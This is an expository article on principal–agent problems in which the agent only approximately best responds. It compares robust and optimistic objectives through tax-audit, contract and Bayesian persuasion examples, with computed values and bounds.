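# Optimistic (maxmax) and robust (maxmin) objectives for a principal whose agent approximately best responds

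## The model: commitment, near-optimal replies and two objectives

In a principal–agent problem with commitment, the principal announces a strategy and must keep to it. The agent observes the strategy and replies. Both players' payoffs depend on the strategy and the reply, and the players usually want different things. The standard theory assumes that the agent best responds, meaning that it takes the action with the highest expected payoff for itself. People and algorithms often fall a little short of that because they misjudge probabilities or are still learning what each action yields. A weaker model assumes only that the agent loses at most a small amount, the slack δ, compared with its best response.

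The weaker assumption allows several replies, so the principal must decide which to plan for. Under the robust (maxmin) objective, the principal maximises its payoff assuming the agent picks the near-optimal reply that is worst for the principal. Under the optimistic (maxmax) objective, it assumes the agent picks the one that is best for the principal. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, analyse both and remark that the literature usually omits the optimistic objective. It does appear under other names, such as the "ε-optimistic" approximate equilibrium that *Stackelberg Risk Preference Design* (2022) defines alongside an "ε-robust" one, where ε is the slack.

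### Three instances

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each of its actions, and a follower sees those probabilities before acting. Suppose a tax office commits to auditing each return with probability p. A taxpayer who evades gains 1 if not audited and loses 3 if audited, so evasion is worth 1 − 4p on average, while an honest return is worth 0. The office values an honest return at 1 and an evader's return at 0, and each audit costs it 0.4. At p = 1/4 the taxpayer is indifferent. If the taxpayer then files honestly, the office earns 1 − 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.9. Auditing more often would waste money, and the taxpayer would gain by evading if the office audited less often.

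In contract design, the principal pays for results because it cannot observe effort. Suppose a sale is worth 10 to a firm, and a salesperson closes it with probability 0.7 when working hard and 0.2 otherwise. Hard work costs the salesperson 1. With a bonus of t per sale, working hard raises the salesperson's expected bonus by 0.5t, which covers the cost of effort if t is at least 2. If the firm sets t = 2 and the salesperson works hard, its expected profit is 0.7 × (10 − 2) = 5.6, compared with 2 without a bonus.

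In Bayesian persuasion, the principal influences the agent with information instead of money. The principal (the sender) knows something that the agent (the receiver) does not, and commits in advance to a rule for revealing it. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) illustrates this with a seller of apples. An apple is good with probability 1/3. The buyer gains 1 from buying a good apple and loses 1 from buying a bad one, so without further information the buyer does not buy. If the seller always reveals the quality, the buyer buys a third of the time. The seller can do better by labeling every good apple and half of the bad ones "probably good". An apple with this label is equally likely to be good or bad, so the buyer is indifferent between buying it and not. If the buyer buys when indifferent, the seller makes a sale two times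 out of three.

In each of these cases the best strategy leaves the agent exactly indifferent, and the principal's payoff depends on how the agent breaks the tie. Moving slightly away from the tie helps only if the agent optimises perfectly. Yang and Zhang let their seller mislabel bad apples with probability 0.499 instead of one half, which makes the buyer strictly prefer to buy. But a buyer who believes the share of good apples is 0.32 instead of 1/3 will never buy under that rule. This fragility is typical of Stackelberg games. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that, in almost all games, an optimal commitment is unstable whenever it mixes several actions, meaning that if the leader plays too close to it, a follower who gives up a little of its own payoff can push the leader's payoff far below the optimum.

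### The common form

All three problems fit one mould, which goes back to Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*. In that model the agent has private information and takes an action that the principal cannot control, and the principal chooses among finitely many decisions. Gan, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, let the decision range over any closed convex set and added room for constraints, which brought contracts, persuasion and Stackelberg games under the same roof. Lin and Chen then dropped the agent's private information. Their version has these parts:

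- The principal has a convex and compact set X of decisions x, and the agent has a finite set A of actions a.
- There is a finite set S of signals s, at least as many as there are actions. A signal often amounts to a recommendation of what to do.
- The principal's utility is u(x, a) and the agent's is v(x, a). For a fixed action both are linear in x.
- A strategy π gives each signal s a probability πₛ and a decision xₛ.

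In the tax game x is the audit probability, and in a contract it is the list of payments, one for each outcome. Compactness then means a cap on payments. This cap can bind, because Gan and colleagues point to contract problems with privately informed agents in which the exact optimum would require an infinite payment.

One decision per signal is enough because of linearity. If the principal mixed several decisions for the same signal, an agent who saw only the signal would reply to their average, and both players would earn what the average decision gives them.

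In persuasion the decision is less obvious. Each signal s moves the receiver from the prior belief μ₀ to a posterior belief μₛ, and the model treats that posterior as the sender's decision xₛ. The sender cannot choose posteriors freely, because on average they have to return to the prior:

Σₛ πₛ μₛ = μ₀

The literature calls this condition Bayes plausibility. The apple seller satisfies it because "probably good" comes with probability 2/3 and a belief of 1/2, and the other label comes with probability 1/3 and a belief of 0, so the average belief is 1/3. In general, the constraint is that Σₛ πₛ xₛ must lie in some convex set C. Contracts and Stackelberg games without private information have no such constraint, so a principal facing exact best responses can drop the signals and use its single best decision every time. A sender in persuasion usually cannot, because a posterior used every time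 must equal the prior.

The benchmark for everything that follows is the classic optimum, also known as the Stackelberg value:

U* = max over π of Σₛ πₛ u(xₛ, aₛ)

Here aₛ is an action that maximises v(xₛ, a). If several actions do, aₛ is the one the principal prefers. Breaking ties in the principal's favour is a convention that some have criticised. Under this convention, U* is 0.9 in the tax game, 5.6 in the contract and 2/3 for the apple seller.

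### Per-signal slack and average slack

A reply ρ specifies what the agent does after each signal. A reply can be "within δ of the best response" in two senses, and Lin and Chen study both.

In a per-signal approximate best response, the agent takes one action after each signal, and that action is never more than δ worse than the best one available:

v(xₛ, ρ(s)) ≥ max over a of v(xₛ, a) − δ, for every signal s

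We write D(π, δ) for the set of these replies. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs chooses one of them. Lin and Chen show that if the agent's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and its belief differs from the correct posterior by at most ε in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any event), then its chosen action is within 2ε of optimal. The bound is 2ε because the wrong belief can overstate the chosen action's expected utility by up to ε and understate the best action's by up to ε.

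In an average approximate best response, the agent may randomise, and only its expected loss has to stay within the slack:

Σₛ πₛ × (the agent's expected loss after signal s) ≤ δ

R(π, δ) denotes this set. It suits agents who err at random. A standard example is quantal response, where the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × the action's payoff), so mistakes that lose a lot of payoff are rare but always possible. Lin and Chen place this agent's reply in R(π, δ) with δ = (1 + log(|A|λ))/λ, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions and λ = 100, δ is about 0.06.

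The average version allows large mistakes if they are rare. With δ = 0.01, an agent can take an action that is suboptimal by 0.1 one time in ten, or one that is suboptimal by 1 one time in a hundred. The per-signal version rules out both. The difference matters because the principal's loss need not be proportional to the agent's. As Lin and Chen put it, the agent might take a √δ-suboptimal action with probability √δ, and each such action can reduce the principal's utility by a full unit. An earlier draft, *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023), had separate parameters for the size and frequency of mistakes, which the average version combines into one number.

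The two kinds of slack also differ in whether the agent can shift slack between signals. Under per-signal slack, the worst reply to each signal does not depend on the others, so the principal's worst case is a sum of separate worst cases, as Yang and Zhang note for persuasion. Under average slack, an agent can best respond to most signals, which uses no slack, and then use all of it on the signal where a mistake harms the principal most.

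### Four values around the classic optimum

Write U(π, ρ) for the principal's expected utility when it plays π and the agent replies with ρ. For per-signal slack the two objectives are:

robust value = sup over π of [ min over ρ in D(π, δ) of U(π, ρ) ]

optimistic value = max over π of [ max over ρ in D(π, δ) of U(π, ρ) ]

Putting R(π, δ) in place of D(π, δ) gives the same pair for average slack, so there are four values in all. Lin and Chen (2025), in the conference version of their paper, order them as follows:

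average robust ≤ per-signal robust ≤ U* ≤ per-signal optimistic ≤ average optimistic

The proof relies only on the response sets being nested. An exact best response is also a per-signal approximate one, so D(π, 0) lies inside D(π, δ). If the agent loses at most δ after every signal, its average loss is also at most δ, so D(π, δ) lies inside R(π, δ). For a fixed strategy π, enlarging the response set cannot raise the minimum or lower the maximum. Because this is true for every π, it still holds after the principal optimises over π, which gives the two outer inequalities.

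The inner inequalities follow from a comparison with exact best responses. For any π, the worst reply in D(π, δ) gives the principal no more than the worst exact best response, which gives no more than the best exact best response. The maximum of this last payoff over π is U*, so the per-signal robust value is at most U*. The per-signal optimistic value is at least U* because the favourable best response that attains U* is in D(π, δ).

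The tax game shows the order in numbers. With δ = 0.1:

| Value | Audit rate | What the taxpayer does | Office's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average robust | 0.5 | Evades one time in ten, losing 1 each time | 0.70 |
| Per-signal robust | just above 0.275 | Files honestly, since evading would cost more than 0.1 | close to 0.89 |
| Classic optimum U* | 0.25 | Is indifferent and files honestly | 0.90 |
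| Per-signal optimistic | 0.225 | Files honestly although evading pays 0.1 more | 0.91 |
| Average optimistic | 0.225 | The same | 0.91 |

The office audits half of all returns to reach the average robust value. At that rate, evasion lowers the taxpayer's payoff so much that a slack of 0.1 allows it only one time in ten. At an audit rate of 0.275, the same slack would allow evasion every time.

The robust value is how much the principal can guarantee itself by its choice of strategy if all it knows about the agent is the slack. A tax office that audits slightly more than 27.5 per cent of returns gets nearly 0.89 from any taxpayer who never gives up more than 0.1, whatever causes the taxpayer's errors. The optimistic value is an upper bound on what any strategy can earn the principal from an agent who stays within the slack. In that sense it measures how far the sender can, in the words of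 Chen and Lin, "exploit the receiver's irrational behavior".

However, the audit rate of 0.225 reaches the ceiling of 0.91 only if the taxpayer passes up a gain of 0.1 from evading. A taxpayer who best responds will evade, leaving the office with −0.09. So the strategy that attains the optimistic value can be a poor one to play, even when the value is a useful bound.

The distances on the two sides of U* can be very uneven. Chen and Lin give a persuasion problem with two equally likely states in which the sender earns 1 only if the receiver takes the first action in the first state. The receiver earns 1 only by taking the second action in the second state, so the second action is never worse for the receiver than the first. If ties are broken in the sender's favour, full disclosure earns the sender 1/2. In the worst case, the receiver always takes the second action and the sender gets 0.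 The optimistic value stays at 1/2 for any slack, since the sender can earn only in the first state, which occurs half the time.

This collapse can occur even without slack if the agent breaks ties against the principal. At δ = 0, both optimistic values equal U*, but the robust values may be lower. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017) uses this zero-slack robust value as its solution concept and calls it the "optimal robust payoff".

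### When no strategy attains the robust value

The robust value is defined as a supremum rather than a maximum, unlike the optimistic value, because the principal may be able to get arbitrarily close to it without reaching it. In the tax game, if the office audits at a rate of exactly 0.275, the taxpayer loses exactly 0.1 by evading. D(π, δ) includes replies with a loss of that size, so the worst case is evasion. Any rate above 0.275 rules evasion out, but the office prefers the lowest such rate and no lowest one exists.

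Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, build a game around this problem. The leader has three actions and the follower two. The cells give the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

| | j₁ | j₂ |
|---|---|---|
| i₁ | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| i₂ | 0, −δ | 1, 0 |
| i₃ | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The leader wants the outcome (i₂, j₂). If it plays i₂ for certain, j₁ gives the follower exactly δ less than j₂, so the follower may choose j₁, which gives the leader 0. If δ < 1 and the leader moves a small probability ξ > 0 to i₁, the gap rises above δ. The follower must then play j₂, and the leader gets 1 − ξ. This payoff approaches 1 as ξ shrinks, but at ξ = 0 the follower may choose j₁ again. The supremum of the leader's guaranteed payoff is therefore 1, and no strategy attains it.

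Gan and colleagues fix this by replacing "at most δ worse" with "strictly less than δ worse" in the definition of the response set. This removes j₁ from the response set at i₂ itself, so the leader earns 1 by playing i₂. They prove that with the strict inequality, an optimal robust strategy exists for every δ > 0 in every Stackelberg game with finitely many actions. To prove this, they divide the leader's strategies into regions according to which replies are near-optimal, solve a linear program on each, and show that at least one region contains a true optimum.

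Intuitively, with the strict inequality, the principal's guarantee cannot suddenly drop at the limit of a sequence of strategies. Suppose that a reply that harms the principal is less than δ worse for the agent than the best reply at the limit. Because payoffs are continuous, the same is true at strategies close to the limit, so the principal already faces that reply there. With the weak inequality, the guarantee can drop, because a reply that is exactly δ worse at the limit may be slightly more than δ worse at every strategy in the sequence.

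Average slack removes the drop in a different way. If a randomised reply uses up the whole allowance, mixing in a little of the exact best response brings the agent's loss strictly below δ, so the reply stays within the allowance when the principal's strategy changes slightly. This is why the office in the tax game attains its 0.70 by auditing exactly half of the returns. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025), a text on optimisation problems with a second one nested inside, notes that sets of approximate solutions usually vary more smoothly than sets of exact ones. It proves that, under convexity conditions, the worst-case problem has a solution when the nested problem may be solved approximately.

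Neither repair works at δ = 0. The strict definition would leave the agent with no allowed action, because no action can fall short of the best by less than 0, so Gan and colleagues use the ordinary best-response set there. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) shows the consequence for players who evaluate payoffs with risk measures: an equilibrium always exists if ties are broken favourably, but may not exist if they are broken unfavourably, even when each player has only two actions.

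The choice between the strict and weak inequalities is partly a matter of taste. Yang and Zhang adopt the strict version for persuasion and call it "a non-essential choice", since one could keep the weak version and work with the supremum. The two versions can give different robust values only at a δ where the robust value jumps, because the weak response set contains the strict one at the same δ and lies inside the strict one at any larger δ. The weak robust value therefore lies between the strict values at δ and at any larger δ. Gan and colleagues prove that in Stackelberg games the robust value is continuous as long as δ is smaller than the inducibility gap, the margin by which the principal can make any chosen agent action better than all others.

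The optimistic value of 0.91 is attained only under the opposite convention. At an audit rate of 0.225, the honest taxpayer gives up exactly 0.1. If the definition excluded a loss of exactly 0.1, the office would have to audit slightly more often, and it could approach 0.91 but not reach it. Lin and Chen therefore keep the weak inequality for both objectives and write a supremum only for the robust one.

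## A persuasion example with every value computed

Lin and Chen analyse a small persuasion problem that has simple formulas for the classic optimum and all four values around it. It is the apple seller's problem with a prior of μ₀ = 0.3 instead of 1/3. The state is Good or Bad, and the receiver chooses between action a (buying the apple) and action b (not buying it). Action a gives the receiver 1 in the Good state and −1 in the Bad state, while b always gives 0. The sender earns 1 from a and 0 from b, whatever the state.

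It is also the judge example from Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, with different labels. In the original, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant who is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge earns 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. Only the difference between the two actions matters for the receiver's choice, and that difference is the same in both versions. If the receiver believes that the state is Good with probability μ, then a is better than b by

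μ × 1 + (1 − μ) × (−1) = 2μ − 1

### The classic optimum

As with the apples, the sender earns 0 if it reveals nothing and μ₀ = 0.3 if it reveals everything.

A receiver that best responds and breaks ties in the sender's favour takes a whenever its posterior is at least 1/2. Bayes plausibility limits how often this can happen. If posteriors of 1/2 or more occur with total probability p, the average posterior is at least p/2. The average must equal μ₀, so p is at most 2μ₀. The sender reaches this limit with two signals, "yes" and "no", where "yes" leads to a posterior of exactly 1/2 and "no" to a posterior of 0:

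U* = 2μ₀ = 0.6

To produce these posteriors, the sender says "yes" whenever the state is Good and 3/7 of the time when it is Bad. "Yes" then has probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and half of that comes from the Good state.

Kamenica and Gentzkow get the same answer from a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's posterior μ. The payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at μ = 1/2. By mixing two posteriors, the sender can reach any point on the line segment between the corresponding points of the graph. The best segment at a prior of 0.3 runs from the origin to (1/2, 1). Its height is 2μ, so the sender gets 0.6 at the prior.

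### Per-signal slack moves the step

Under per-signal slack, the receiver may refuse (that is, take b) as long as a is better by no more than δ. To rule out refusal, the sender needs 2μ − 1 > δ, or a posterior above (1 + δ)/2. The corner of the step therefore moves to the right, and the line from the origin becomes flatter:

per-signal robust value = μ₀ / ((1 + δ)/2) = 2μ₀/(1 + δ)

With δ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.505 and the value is 0.594. As in the tax game, the sender can approach this value but not reach it.

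For the optimistic value the corner moves to the left. The receiver may take a as long as a is worse by no more than δ, which is true from a posterior of (1 − δ)/2 upwards:

per-signal optimistic value = 2μ₀/(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.01, the sender aims for a posterior of 0.495 and earns 0.606. The formula applies up to δ = 1 − 2μ₀ = 0.4, where the threshold equals the prior and a favourable receiver takes action a without any persuasion.

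Two signals are enough in this example, but they are not always enough under the robust objective. Yang and Zhang find that, in a problem with two actions and three states, a sender restricted to one signal per action may get only half of the best robust payoff.

### Average slack

With average slack, the optimistic value follows from a short accounting argument. Let p be the probability that the receiver takes a, and let g be the probability that it takes a and the state is Good. The receiver's expected payoff is g − (p − g) = 2g − p. It could get at least 0 by always taking b, so if it loses at most δ compared with its best response, its payoff is at least −δ. This gives p ≤ 2g + δ. Since g cannot exceed μ₀,

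average optimistic value = 2μ₀ + δ

A sender facing δ = 0.01 attains this by saying "yes" with probability 0.61, which gives a posterior of 0.3/0.61, or about 0.492. The receiver then loses about 0.0164 each time it takes a. Per-signal slack would not allow this loss because it exceeds δ. Average slack does, because the receiver loses nothing after "no", so its average loss is 0.61 × 0.0164, or about 0.01.

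The robust value takes more work. Suppose that "yes" leads to a posterior m above 1/2 and "no" to a posterior of 0. Then "yes" has probability μ₀/m. Each refusal after "yes" costs the receiver 2m − 1, so with an allowance of δ it can refuse with total probability δ/(2m − 1). The sender is left with

f(m) = μ₀/m − δ/(2m − 1)

A higher m makes "yes" rarer but also makes refusals more expensive for the receiver. Setting the derivative to zero gives μ₀/m² = 2δ/(2m − 1)², and taking square roots gives the best posterior:

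m* = 1 / (2 − √(2δ/μ₀))

Substituting m* into f yields

average robust value = 2μ₀ − 2√(2μ₀δ) + δ = (√(2μ₀) − √δ)²

With δ = 0.01, m* is about 0.574. The sender says "yes" with probability 0.5225, the receiver refuses with total probability 0.0675, and the sender earns 0.455.

This calculation gives the value that a two-signal scheme can guarantee. Lin and Chen prove that no scheme can guarantee more, however many signals it uses, so the value is exact. In their proof, the worst receiver solves a knapsack problem, choosing which signals to refuse while losing at most δ in expected utility. Refusing a signal with posterior μ loses 2μ − 1 per unit of probability. The receiver therefore refuses the signals with posteriors closest to 1/2 first, until its total loss reaches δ at some signal k with posterior μₖ.

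The other signals with posteriors no higher than μₖ earn the sender nothing, but refusing them uses up some of the receiver's allowance. For each unit of probability on a signal with posterior μₛ, refusing it uses allowance that could have covered (2μₛ − 1)/(2μₖ − 1) refusals of signal k. The sender could instead have used the same Good states to send signal k with additional probability μₛ/μₖ. This second number is at least as large as the first because μₛ ≤ μₖ. Adding these signals therefore never helps the sender, who earns at most f(μₖ), which is at most f(m*).

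The formula applies as long as δ is below μ₀/2 = 0.15. At δ = 0.15 the best posterior reaches 1, which is full disclosure. For larger δ, full disclosure remains optimal and earns the sender μ₀ − δ, which falls to 0 at δ = 0.3.

### The five values side by side

| Value | Formula | Posterior after "yes" (δ = 0.01) | Payoff (δ = 0.01) | Payoff (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average robust | 2μ₀ − 2√(2μ₀δ) + δ | 0.574 | 0.455 | 0.210 |
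| Per-signal robust | 2μ₀/(1 + δ) | just above 0.505 | 0.594 | 0.545 |
| Classic optimum U* | 2μ₀ | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Per-signal optimistic | 2μ₀/(1 − δ) | 0.495 | 0.606 | 0.667 |
| Average optimistic | 2μ₀ + δ | 0.492 | 0.610 | 0.700 |

Three of the four values stay close to U* when the slack is small, differing from it by at most 0.01 at δ = 0.01. The average robust value is 0.145 below U* at the same δ, and this gap shrinks slowly. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, still leaves a gap of about 0.015.

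The loss is this large because the sender loses in two ways. If it raises the posterior slightly above 1/2, to 1/2 + x, "yes" becomes rarer by about 4μ₀x, and the receiver can still refuse with probability δ/(2x). If x is proportional to δ, this refusal probability does not shrink as δ falls. The best compromise makes x proportional to √δ, so both terms are of order √δ. Lin and Chen use the example to show that the square-root loss in their general bounds is unavoidable.

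Under the optimistic objective, the sender faces no such compromise, because the receiver's errors help the sender. Each unit of utility the receiver sacrifices gives the sender at most one extra unit of probability.

### What each scheme earns from each receiver

The values above assume that the sender has correctly guessed how the receiver will err. The next table drops that assumption by pairing each scheme designed for a per-signal slack of 0.01 with four receivers. Two of them use the slack, one against the sender and one in its favour. The other two best respond exactly but break ties differently. The table also includes full disclosure for comparison.

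| Scheme | "Yes" when the state is Bad | Worst reply within the slack | Exact best response, ties against the sender | Exact best response, ties for the sender | Best reply within the slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (posterior just above 0.505) | 42.0% | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| Classic (posterior 0.5) | 42.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Optimistic (posterior 0.495) | 43.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.606 |
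| Full disclosure | 0% | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The first three schemes are almost identical, yet the payoff can be 0.594 or 0. All three send "yes" whenever the state is Good, and they differ by less than two percentage points in how often they send it when the state is Bad.

The robust scheme earns about 0.594 from every receiver in the table. The classic scheme earns slightly more if the receiver breaks the tie in the sender's favour and nothing otherwise. Chen and Lin likewise point out that the judge may acquit every time under the classic scheme.

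The optimistic scheme is the only one that fails against both exact best responders. At a posterior of 0.495, action a is worth −0.01 to the receiver, so a receiver that makes no mistakes always refuses it, however it breaks ties. Because the scheme relies on a mistake in the sender's favour, the sender earns nothing against the rational receiver that the classic theory assumes. Telling the truth would have earned 0.3.

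The possible gain is small by comparison. Suppose the sender believes that the receiver will make the favourable mistake with probability q and will otherwise refuse. The optimistic scheme beats the robust one only if q × 2μ₀/(1 − δ) is more than 2μ₀/(1 + δ), which means

q > (1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

With δ = 0.01 the sender has to be more than 98 per cent sure. With δ = 0.1 the gain is larger, but the sender still needs to be about 82 per cent sure.

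The favourable mistake could arise, for example, from a wrong prior. A receiver that knows the optimistic scheme but thinks the Good state has probability 0.305 has a posterior slightly above 1/2 after "yes" and takes a. A receiver whose prior is correct or too low does not take a. The robust scheme persuades any receiver whose prior is above about 0.296, so it still works if the prior is slightly off in either direction.

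However, the robust scheme's guarantee depends on the kind of slack. If the receiver has an average slack of 0.01, it can refuse every "yes" at a posterior just above 0.505 and leave the sender with nothing, because refusing lowers the receiver's average payoff by only about 0.594 × 0.01 = 0.006. A sender worried about such a receiver has to raise the posterior to 0.574, which reduces the sender's payoff from 0.6 to 0.5225 if the receiver turns out to be rational.

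### When more information can replace a favourable tie

The sender can protect itself against per-signal slack at little loss, because a little more information turns the receiver's tie at 1/2 into a strict preference. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) show in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* that, with finitely many states and actions, the sender can get arbitrarily close to U* even if the receiver breaks every tie against it, if every action that is optimal for the receiver at some belief is the only optimal action at some other belief. The example meets this condition, since a is the only optimal action above 1/2 and b is the only optimal action below it.

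Lipnowski and colleagues also change the judge example so that the condition fails. The judge can now sentence a guilty defendant to either life in prison or death, and regards the two as equivalent. The prosecutor values a life sentence at 1, an acquittal at 0 and the death penalty at −1. If the defendant is guilty with probability 0.25, the classic scheme leads to a posterior of 1/2 with probability 0.5. The prosecutor's expected payoff is 0.5 if the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour and −0.5 if the judge breaks them against the prosecutor. More information cannot help, because the judge is indifferent between the two sentences at every belief. If the judge breaks ties against the prosecutor, the prosecutor does best by revealing nothing and getting 0.

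Such cases are rare. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, study a sender who knows the receiver's utilities only to within a small interval. They prove that the sender's value is robust to this uncertainty exactly when it is robust to unfavourable tie-breaking, and that it is robust to both in almost all finite persuasion problems.

One of the exceptions shows that a scheme designed for a favourable reply can carry little risk. A job candidate is qualified with probability 1/2 and earns 1 from a long-term contract, 0.1 from a short-term one and 0 from a rejection. The recruiter is almost indifferent between the two contracts when certain that the candidate is qualified, and otherwise never prefers the long-term one. A candidate who plans for the worst aims for a short-term contract by inducing a posterior of 0.75 with probability 2/3,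 and earns about 0.067. Full disclosure earns 0.5 if the recruiter is willing to offer the long-term contract, and 0.05 if not. By choosing full disclosure, the candidate can therefore lose at most about 0.017 and gain more than 0.4. In the example with the Good and Bad states, by contrast, the sender risks losing 0.594 to gain 0.012 when the per-signal slack is 0.01.

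## How far each objective can lie from the classic optimum

In the example with the Good and Bad states, both optimistic values and the per-signal robust value differ from U* roughly in proportion to δ, while the average robust value falls short by order √δ. Lin and Chen prove that the distances grow no faster than these rates in any problem of the common form, provided the principal can make any given action strictly best for the agent. The size of that margin determines how much a given slack matters.

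### The inducibility gap

For each agent action a, take the decision at which a beats the agent's next-best action by the widest margin. The inducibility gap G is the smallest of these margins:

G = min over a of max over x of [ v(x, a) − max over a′ ≠ a of v(x, a′) ]

In the tax game, evasion is better than honesty by 1 if the office never audits, and honesty is better by 3 if it always audits, so G = 1. In the persuasion example, each action is better by 1 when the receiver is certain of the state, so G is again 1.

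An action can have a positive margin without being best in any state. Suppose a receiver's payoff is 1 for guessing correctly which of two states holds, 0 for guessing wrong and 0.6 for abstaining. A receiver who knows the state never abstains, but at a belief of 1/2 abstaining beats either guess by 0.1, so G = 0.1. If the payoff for abstaining were 0.5, a coin toss between the two guesses would do just as well at every belief, and G would be 0.

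In general, G is positive exactly when no action is weakly dominated. An action is weakly dominated if some mixture of the other actions is at least as good for the agent at every decision. If an action is strictly best at some decision, no mixture of the others can match it there. Conversely, if the principal cannot make some action a₀ strictly best at any decision, then at every decision some other action is at least as good as a₀, though possibly a different one each time. By the minimax theorem, a single mixture of the other actions is then at least as good as a₀ at every decision. The earlier draft by Chen and Lin required each action to be uniquely best in some state, which would rule out the receiver who can abstain for 0.6.

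When the agent best responds exactly, assuming a positive gap is a mild restriction. Gan and colleagues point out that almost all Stackelberg games have a non-zero gap, and that if the gap is negative, the agent has an action that is never a best response and can be deleted. When the agent only approximately best responds, deleting that action may change the answer, because the agent might still take it.

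### The bounds and their constants

The bounds of Lin and Chen use three more constants. The principal's utility lies between −B and B. For a fixed action, it changes by at most L per unit of distance when the decision changes. The diameter diam(X) is the largest distance between two decisions. Without a constraint on the average decision, let K = L × diam(X), which is the most the principal's payoff can change, for a fixed agent action, as the decision moves across X. Then, for δ < G:

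- optimistic value ≤ U* + Kδ/G, for both kinds of slack
- per-signal robust value ≥ U* − Kδ/G
- average robust value ≥ U* − 2√(2BKδ/G), if δ is also below GK/(2B)

With a constraint such as Bayes plausibility, the average decision must lie in a set C. The bounds keep the same form, but K gains a second term:

K = L × diam(X) + 2B × diam(X)/dist(C, ∂X)

Here dist(C, ∂X) is the distance from C to the boundary of X. It has to be positive, and δ has to be below G × dist(C, ∂X)/diam(X).

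Lin and Chen work out the constants for the three standard problems:

| Problem | Optimistic and per-signal robust values differ from U* by at most | Average robust value falls short by at most |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg game | 2Bδ/G | 4B√(δ/G) |
| Contract with payments up to P and rewards up to R | Pδ/G | 2√(2(R + P)Pδ/G) |
| Persuasion where the least likely state has probability p₀ | 2B(1 + 2/p₀)δ/G | 4B√((1 + 2/p₀)δ/G) |

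These constants make the bounds loose. In the persuasion example with δ = 0.01, the table's upper bound on the optimistic value is U* + 0.153, but the true excess over U* is at most 0.01. The lower bound on the average robust value is negative and therefore uninformative, although the true value is 0.455. The bounds are more useful for showing how the distances shrink with δ than for predicting a payoff.

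### Turning a favourable mistake into a best response

To prove the optimistic bound, Lin and Chen start with any strategy π and any reply ρ whose average loss to the agent is at most δ. They alter π slightly so that the agent's old behaviour becomes an exact best response. By the definition of U*, the altered pair earns the principal at most U*, so the original pair cannot earn much more. Without a constraint on the average decision, the proof goes as follows:

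1. If the agent randomises after a signal s, split s into several signals, one for each action a that the agent takes. Send each new signal as often as the agent took that action after s. Let d be the amount the agent loses by taking a at the decision xₛ.
2. Choose a decision yₐ at which a beats every other action by at least G. Replace xₛ by the mixture (1 − θ)xₛ + θyₐ, where θ = d/(G + d).
3. At xₛ, action a is at most d worse than any other action, and at yₐ it is at least G better. By linearity, its lead over any other action at the mixture is at least −(1 − θ)d + θG = 0. Taking a is now an exact best response.
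4. The decision has moved by at most θ × diam(X), so the principal has lost at most Kθ on this signal. Since θ ≤ d/G and the average of d is at most δ, the average loss is at most Kδ/G.

The altered pair earns at most U*, so the original pair earned at most U* + Kδ/G. Splitting the signals does not raise the benchmark U*, because the principal could merge all signals that lead to the same action and use their average decision. By linearity, that action would still be best for the agent.

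In the tax game with δ = 0.1, the optimistic office audits at a rate of 0.225, and at that rate honesty lowers the taxpayer's payoff by 0.1. If the office always audits, honesty raises the taxpayer's payoff by 3. Mixing the optimistic strategy with always auditing, with weight 0.1/3.1 on the latter, raises the audit rate to 0.25 and makes the taxpayer indifferent. The office's payoff falls from 0.91 to 0.90, which is the classic optimum.

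The argument depends on payoffs being linear in the decision. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* gives an example with nonlinear payoffs in which no nearby commitment makes the follower's favourable reply its unique best response. This happens because the follower's utility has a flat stretch, where mixing in another strategy does not create a strict preference.

### Protecting the classic optimum against per-signal slack

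The lower bound on the per-signal robust value comes from the same mixing in the opposite direction. Suppose a strategy attains U* and the agent takes action a after signal s. The principal can mix xₛ with yₐ, putting weight θ slightly above δ/G on yₐ. Action a was at least as good as any other at xₛ, so at the mixture it is better than every other action by at least θG, which is more than δ. An agent with per-signal slack δ must therefore take it. The principal loses at most Kθ, and θ can be arbitrarily close to δ/G, so the per-signal robust value is at least U* − Kδ/G.

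For Stackelberg games with payoffs between 0 and 1, Gan and colleagues had already proved that the leader loses at most δ/G. Their constant is half the one in the table, because they use the fact that the leader earns at least 0 at the decision mixed in. This gives a guarantee of (1 − δ/G)U*. One of their examples, with one parameter set to zero, shows that the bound cannot be improved in general:

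| | j₁ | j₂ |
|---|---|---|
| i₁ | 1, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| i₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| i₃ | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The leader wants (i₁, j₁), but the follower is indifferent between its two actions at i₁. To make j₁ better for the follower than its other action by δ, the leader must play i₃ with probability δ, which lowers the leader's payoff by δ. Here G = U* = 1, and the robust value is 1 − δ.

The bound applies to a perturbed strategy, so it does not protect a leader that plays the classic optimum itself. *Pure or Unstable* shows that the loss from a tie broken against the leader at a mixed optimum is rarely small. If the leader's payoffs are independent and uniform on [−W, W], the probability that the optimum is mixed and such a tie would lower the leader's payoff by at most g is of order g/W.

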